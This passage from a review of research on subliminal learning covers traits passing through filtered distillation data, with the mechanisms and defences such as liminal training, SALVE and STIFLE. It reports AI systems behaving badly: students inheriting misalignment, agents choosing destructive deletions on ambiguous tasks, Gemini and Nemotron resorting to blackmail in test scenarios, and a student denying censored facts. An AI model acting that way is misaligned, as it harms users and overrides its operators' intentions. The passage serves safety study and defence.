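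Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular tokens. When they applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference remained. When they applied it everywhere except at that word, little of the preference remained. With an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark turns in every conversation. Training seems to tie the change to tokens that are always present in the training data, and the change affects the student's answers only when those tokens appear again.

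Much of the change happens in early layers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AI agents found high-rank LoRA transferred a preference for cats better when it adapted only the first half of Qwen's layers. The researchers confirmed this for five traits. These findings fit the steering-vector account, because an early layer can add a vector at a fixed token and later layers can use it when the model answers.

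The claim about rank has not held up as well. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a larger one in their setup. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and excluded students whose answers had become incoherent. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank increased. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, students named cats in 87% of answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning.

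That still leaves a large gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but Feng and colleagues found that LoRA is not the only way to produce transfer. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference. With an added penalty on large weight changes, it acquired the preference at least roughly as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty. Low rank and the penalty both restrict how freely the student can fit its data. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simpler solutions, and that the teacher's preference is part of a simple solution. They also found that full fine-tuning can transfer the preference, but needs orders of magnitude more distinct examples than rank-2 LoRA.

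Amjith and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. With 100,000 lists, the log-probability of the teacher's trait rose by 3.42 at rank 256, almost as much as the 3.87 rise at rank 8. Fully fine-tuned students of cat-loving teachers still generated cats more often than the original model did.

Blank and colleagues failed to transfer preferences with full fine-tuning when they prompted the teacher. When they steered the teacher instead, traits such as talking like a pirate did transfer, though less strongly than with LoRA. Feng and colleagues report that Morgulis and Hewitt also achieved transfer from steered teachers with full fine-tuning.

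Findings conflict on whether transfer depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which overwhelmed the weak signal along the teacher's vector. Transfer returned when they froze those weights and scaled all the others equally. This explanation of their own failure is convincing, but Nief and colleagues, Morgulis and Hewitt, and Tang and colleagues all obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, although in Pythia it needed a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues tried the settings of Nief's team and could not reproduce the result. Adam evidently makes transfer easier, but it is probably not necessary.

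*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) challenges the LoRA explanation more directly. Two Llama-3 models in the study showed very little transfer under the standard LoRA recipe, even with a tuned learning rate. But training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each input token into a vector, did transfer the preference without LoRA. Training only the unembedding matrix, which converts the final internal state into scores for the next token, had no comparable effect, although the two matrices are the same size.

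Like LoRA, embedding training restricts what can change, since it directly changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in the training inputs. When the student is later asked about animals, the tokens that appear again are mainly those of the system prompt and the formatting, which is also where Nief and colleagues found the effect. Hu and colleagues strengthened transfer with LoRA by appending 16 random tokens or a string of emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. They reasoned that the extra tokens would give the student more room to store something like the teacher's prompt.

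Their results also help explain why some models seem resistant to subliminal learning. With a search method called SALVE, they recovered prompts that named the teacher's animal even from lists that had no effect on a Llama student. The lists carried a trace of the teacher's preference, but standard training on them did not make the student adopt it.

It is unclear whether the LoRA explanation applies to the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. The explanation doesn't apply to the small digit networks, which update all their weights with plain gradient descent. The steering-vector account doesn't seem to cover them either. When Blank and colleagues let a digit student train only its biases (the constants added at each layer), which is the closest equivalent to learning a steering vector, its accuracy stayed near 10%.

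LoRA makes transfer much easier, especially with a prompted teacher and around 10,000 lists, but it isn't required. Nief and colleagues make a stronger case that the results depend on the prompt. A student can show no trace of a preference under one system prompt and express it in half its answers under another.

### A preference without a teacher

Training on numbers can change a model's preferences even when the numbers come from a neutral source, so the experiments need control students. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trait's initial probability strongly predicts how unstable the trait is during such training. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo from November 2026, showed that researchers can control the direction of these shifts.

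The researchers generated nearly 20,000 lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999 without a teacher model. They trained a LoRA student on all the lists and used its gradients to estimate how much training on each number would push the student towards answering "elephant" instead of another animal. Then they trained a fresh student on the same lists, but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against "elephant". The student still saw those numbers in the lists but was not trained to predict them.

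Llama-3.2-1B named elephants in 17% of answers before training and 80% afterwards. Removing the numbers that pushed the model most strongly towards "elephant" reduced the rate to about zero, while removing numbers at random made almost no difference. The method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

Long and Paulo used questions about animals to choose the numbers, so information about elephants still entered the experiment. But no model that likes elephants had to write the numbers. Each number apparently makes the student slightly more or less likely to favour an animal, and in uniformly random lists these effects roughly cancel. Selecting the numbers stops the effects from cancelling, and a teacher with a favourite animal may do the same when it writes some numbers more often than others.

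The pushes come from many numbers, not just a special few. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by estimated effect, divided them into ten equal groups and left out one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups. This looks more like many small influences than the rare divergence tokens of Schrodi and colleagues, though the two experiments use different data and models.

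The most effective numbers differed between models, even between those built with the same training recipe but a different random seed or order of training data. Scores calculated before any training on the lists worked much less well, raising the elephant rate to only 25–28%. A number's effect on the preference for elephants therefore depends on the student's current weights and changes as the student learns.

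## What it means for distillation and data filtering

Many developers train models on text that other models wrote. How much subliminal learning should concern them depends partly on how the two models are related. A developer meets the same-base-model condition exactly by having a model write its own fine-tuning data, or by using a fine-tuned version of a model to write data for another version. Kitkana and Arora point out that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher, because distillation then works better.

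A large model that teaches a separately trained small one usually doesn't meet the condition. Transfer is then weaker, though not always absent. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, 18% of students trained on number lists beat every control student. Those students had a median gain of 1.9 percentage points. When the pairs combined Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 2.5 points.

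A student can also inherit traits through on-policy distillation, where it writes the text itself and the teacher only scores the tokens. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed this way to students built on the same model as the teacher, and more strongly than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A developer who filters the text in this setup checks only the student's writing, not the scores through which the teacher influences it.

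However, the teacher's token scores can relate quite directly to the trait. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer dropped sharply when the team excluded animal names from the loss, which suggests that much of the signal came from the teacher's inflated scores for animal words.

### Paraphrases and agent records

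In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested subliminal learning with ordinary prose whose meaning was fixed in advance. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it write paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed any that contained words connected to the animal, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

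Students of a teacher prompted to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher without that prompt. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. There was no significant effect for owls.

The team then had the dolphin and eagle teachers paraphrase sentences insulting their favourite animals, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The preferences transferred about as strongly as before, with increases of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Paraphrases of the same insults by the unprompted teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mention of the animals doesn't explain the transfer.

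A further check flagged some paraphrases, but a teacher had softened the insults in only nine of them, well under 1% of the sample. No human raters checked the paraphrases as a whole, so subtle differences in meaning could remain. Still, for these two animals, word choice seems to have mattered more than what the sentences said.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, April 2026) describes an experiment closer to a harmful use. Agents are models that act through tools, and developers often train cheaper ones on records of what a stronger agent did. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. This teacher wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words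 like "remove" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a milder action. On average, it chose destruction first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

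Part of the increase did not come from the teacher's habit, because students of a teacher fine-tuned on random harmless tasks also chose destruction first 16.4% of the time. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the plans, which were short and committed to one action immediately. So they built a second test, in which the agent could look things up before acting and its actions took effect.

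| Model | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that the habit itself transferred. The habit appears mainly when instructions are vague. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students almost always complied.

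The plans were more closely related to the trait than number lists are. The prompts still listed the deletion tools, and the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. Which tasks survived could therefore carry information about the teacher even if every surviving plan was harmless. Dang and colleagues raise this possibility, though they also found transfer in larger models where the filter kept most of the data. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, but one of its three runs fell far below the baseline, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families.

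### Inherited quirks in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar problem in its own models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reported that removing bad examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. This had seemed a natural remedy because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining combined with SFT.

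Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To study these two quirks, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model. Both quirks appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but were largely absent when models from other companies had. A third trait, distress at being told repeatedly that it is wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

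Small groups of prompts mattered most. For the date quirk, these were 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 prompts that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with other models' answers removed the quirk, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Google DeepMind counts this result as evidence against explaining it by subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models have different starting weights. That argument isn't decisive, since transfer also occurred between different models in Pythia and OLMo. A stronger reason for doubt is that even the filtered data was related to the traits, whereas number lists are unrelated to owls. Answers that mention dates are plainly related to confusion about dates, and the team suspects that the blackmail comes from a general readiness to play roles. After the deletions, the student still trained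 on thousands of full answers by Gemini, which could contain milder forms of the same habits.

Arthur Conmy reproduced much of this with open models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026). A Nemotron model blackmailed in about 5% of trials, and in 26% after training on answers from Gemma, a model from another family. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with Qwen's reduced it to 8.7%.

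Conmy also trained a Llama model on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. After training, the student denied about 35% of documented facts on topics that China censors, up from about 1%. A classifier had found only four answers in the set that touched on such topics. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that the cause may be more general political content, although this result looks harder to explain than the date quirk.

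### Preference data and other model families

The clearest results across model families come from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, used to train models to prefer that kind of answer. In 2026 Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that training on pairs selected from an existing dataset for their agreement with a prompt can instil the behaviour the prompt describes. The selected pairs look unrelated to the prompt, but they slightly favour the behaviour, and these small effects add up during training.

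Hu and colleagues tested this with prompts for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for malice. They trained the model that had scored the pairs, along with four unrelated models. All five showed more of the intended trait than they had before training, and more than they did when trained on randomly chosen pairs. A plausible reason is that different models' scores largely agree on which of two written answers better suits an instruction, but not on which numbers suit a love of owls.

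According to Tang and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues also reported in 2026 that a modified form of subliminal learning transferred traits between model families and still worked after the data was filtered.

### Holding the student back early

If filters miss the signal, developers can try to change the training instead. Liminal training, proposed in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalises the student for drifting from the base model early on. The loss is

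$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the teacher's data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's. Its weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third pass. This schedule is meant to let the student learn the task later, when the penalty has eased, without picking up the trait first.

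Across five open models, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by only 0.2. When the models trained on chains of thought for mathematics problems, the average gain was 3.32 points under ordinary training and 0.85 under liminal training. The students' mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points under ordinary training and 22.2 under liminal training. Liminal training worked less well on some models. Gemma still gained 4.14 points on the trait, and Llama's mathematics score improved by 7.3 points less than under ordinary training.

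The timing of the penalty matters. In a separate test, the teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the student later answered English questions in French about 75% of the time. Liminal training kept the rate at its original 5.5%, while applying the penalty only in the last pass left it at 39%. French is not a hidden trait, but the comparison suggests that a late penalty can't fully undo what the student has already learned.

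These trait figures are averages over all of training, so a method that merely delayed the trait would also score well. Kitkana and Arora saw such a delay on MNIST, where learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and students ended with 48.97% accuracy on digits, compared with 55.28% without the defence. The published curves for one small Qwen model look better, with the trait staying close to the control's level.

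Restraining the student during training doesn't always reduce the transfer of traits. Feng and colleagues found that a penalty on large weight changes strengthened it. Liminal training, which instead penalises changes in the model's outputs, has shown promise so far against the transfer of animal preferences. Its developers don't know why it works, and they couldn't test it on misalignment because misalignment did not transfer reliably in their models.

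*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports a method that cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss on the main task. The method monitors the student's movement along a known trait direction and penalises movement beyond a set range, so a developer has to know which trait to monitor.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

SALVE, the search method by Hu and colleagues, looks for the trait in the dataset before anyone trains a student on it. It searches for the system prompt that best explains the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher wrote them under a prompt $s^*$. The expected loss of the same model under any other prompt $s$ is

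$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

$H$ is the entropy, the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's answers, and it doesn't depend on $s$. The divergence is never negative and is zero when the two prompts give the same probabilities. The teacher's own prompt therefore gives the lowest possible loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt does as well. This holds for number lists as well as prose, so in principle one can recover the trait from data that contains no words.

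Finding the prompt is the hard part, because nobody can try every possible text. SALVE first uses gradients to learn a soft prompt, a set of vectors that replaces the words in a system prompt. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss on the data.

SALVE recovered a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best earlier method did so in 7. SALVE also worked on diluted data, where its prompts named the animal at roughly the same mixtures at which the data began to affect students.

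The method was much less reliable when the teacher got its trait from a steering vector rather than a prompt. The proof doesn't cover that case, since no written prompt produced the data. The same would be true of a model that became misaligned during training, so 18 out of 20 is probably too optimistic for the cases that worry developers most. On selected preference data, some recovered prompts openly described the sycophancy or malice, while others were merely friendly or made no sense.

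### Finding a trait without knowing it

Researchers can easily search the data for an animal's name when they chose the animal themselves. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called STIFLE for traits that nobody has specified. One teacher generates datasets for several tasks, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on each. The method then compares how the weights of each copy changed. A skill such as summarising should matter more for some tasks than for others, while the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time.

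If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix that describes how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta .$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $S$ shrinks directions that vary a lot and favours those that stay constant. Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance across tasks divided by the square of its average. They prove that the share of the estimate pointing away from the trait, measured by squared length, is at most about

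$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2 ,$$

where the two $\rho$ values are the inconsistencies of the trait and of the most consistent skill. If the trait is ten times more consistent than any skill, at most about 1% of the estimate is wrong. The proof also assumes that the trait is not useful for the tasks.

The team tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including code, news summaries and lists of minerals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In every task where they measured performance, some strength of removal eliminated the animal preference without making the student worse at the task. Changing the weights much further along the same line made the model mention the animal when asked about other subjects, which a developer could use to identify the trait.

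STIFLE's weak point is its assumption that a trait transfers consistently across tasks. A backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, could be rare across tasks and still be dangerous. Egan and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that a trait which transfers erratically is less of a threat because students won't acquire it reliably. Askin and colleagues also found that the same misaligned teacher passed on more or less misalignment depending on the data. In STIFLE's tests, every teacher had the same system prompt for all ten tasks, which makes consistency more likely than it would be in practice. The method has so far worked only on animal preferences in one model with low-rank LoRA.

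Another way to detect the teacher's trait needs only the student's weight changes. Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by how closely they matched a student's LoRA update, and the trait was in the top ten for every student across the six main traits they tested. A person could read through a list that short, but a tendency to deceive may be harder to capture in one word than a love of cats.

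### What content filters can and cannot do

Filtering can remove examples that openly show a trait, which is worth doing because visible content can influence any student, whatever its base model. But it can't establish that the remaining data is safe. Dang and colleagues had another model audit their cleaned agent records for any hint of destruction. It removed one record out of 1,200, and the students were no safer. A model that reads records one at a time can miss a signal that exists only across the whole set.

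When a filter finds a suspicious group of prompts, replacing the answers may work better than deleting them. It did for Gemini's quirks and Nemotron's blackmail. Conmy's Llama student also improved after training on an added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model. Its rate of false denials fell from over 30% to about 5%. But this only works if the developer knows which behaviour to correct, and the substitute teacher may have traits of its own.

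Developers can use records of where data came from to check whether the model that wrote it shares a base model with the student, which is when even meaningless data is most likely to carry a trait. The records also help them identify which teacher to examine if a student misbehaves. Gisler and colleagues recommend keeping such records and testing the teacher, and Askin and colleagues argue that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, students were most misaligned on the kinds of task where the teacher was, which suggests where to look for misalignment in a student.

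The student also needs its own tests, because its behavior can't be predicted from its teacher's score. In Google DeepMind's experiments, students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. The tests should include ambiguous tasks like those in the agent study and use several system prompts, since a different prompt can hide a trait. If the tests show misalignment, it may be fairly easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues restored alignment with good examples from almost any single combination of subject and task, or by distilling from an aligned teacher.
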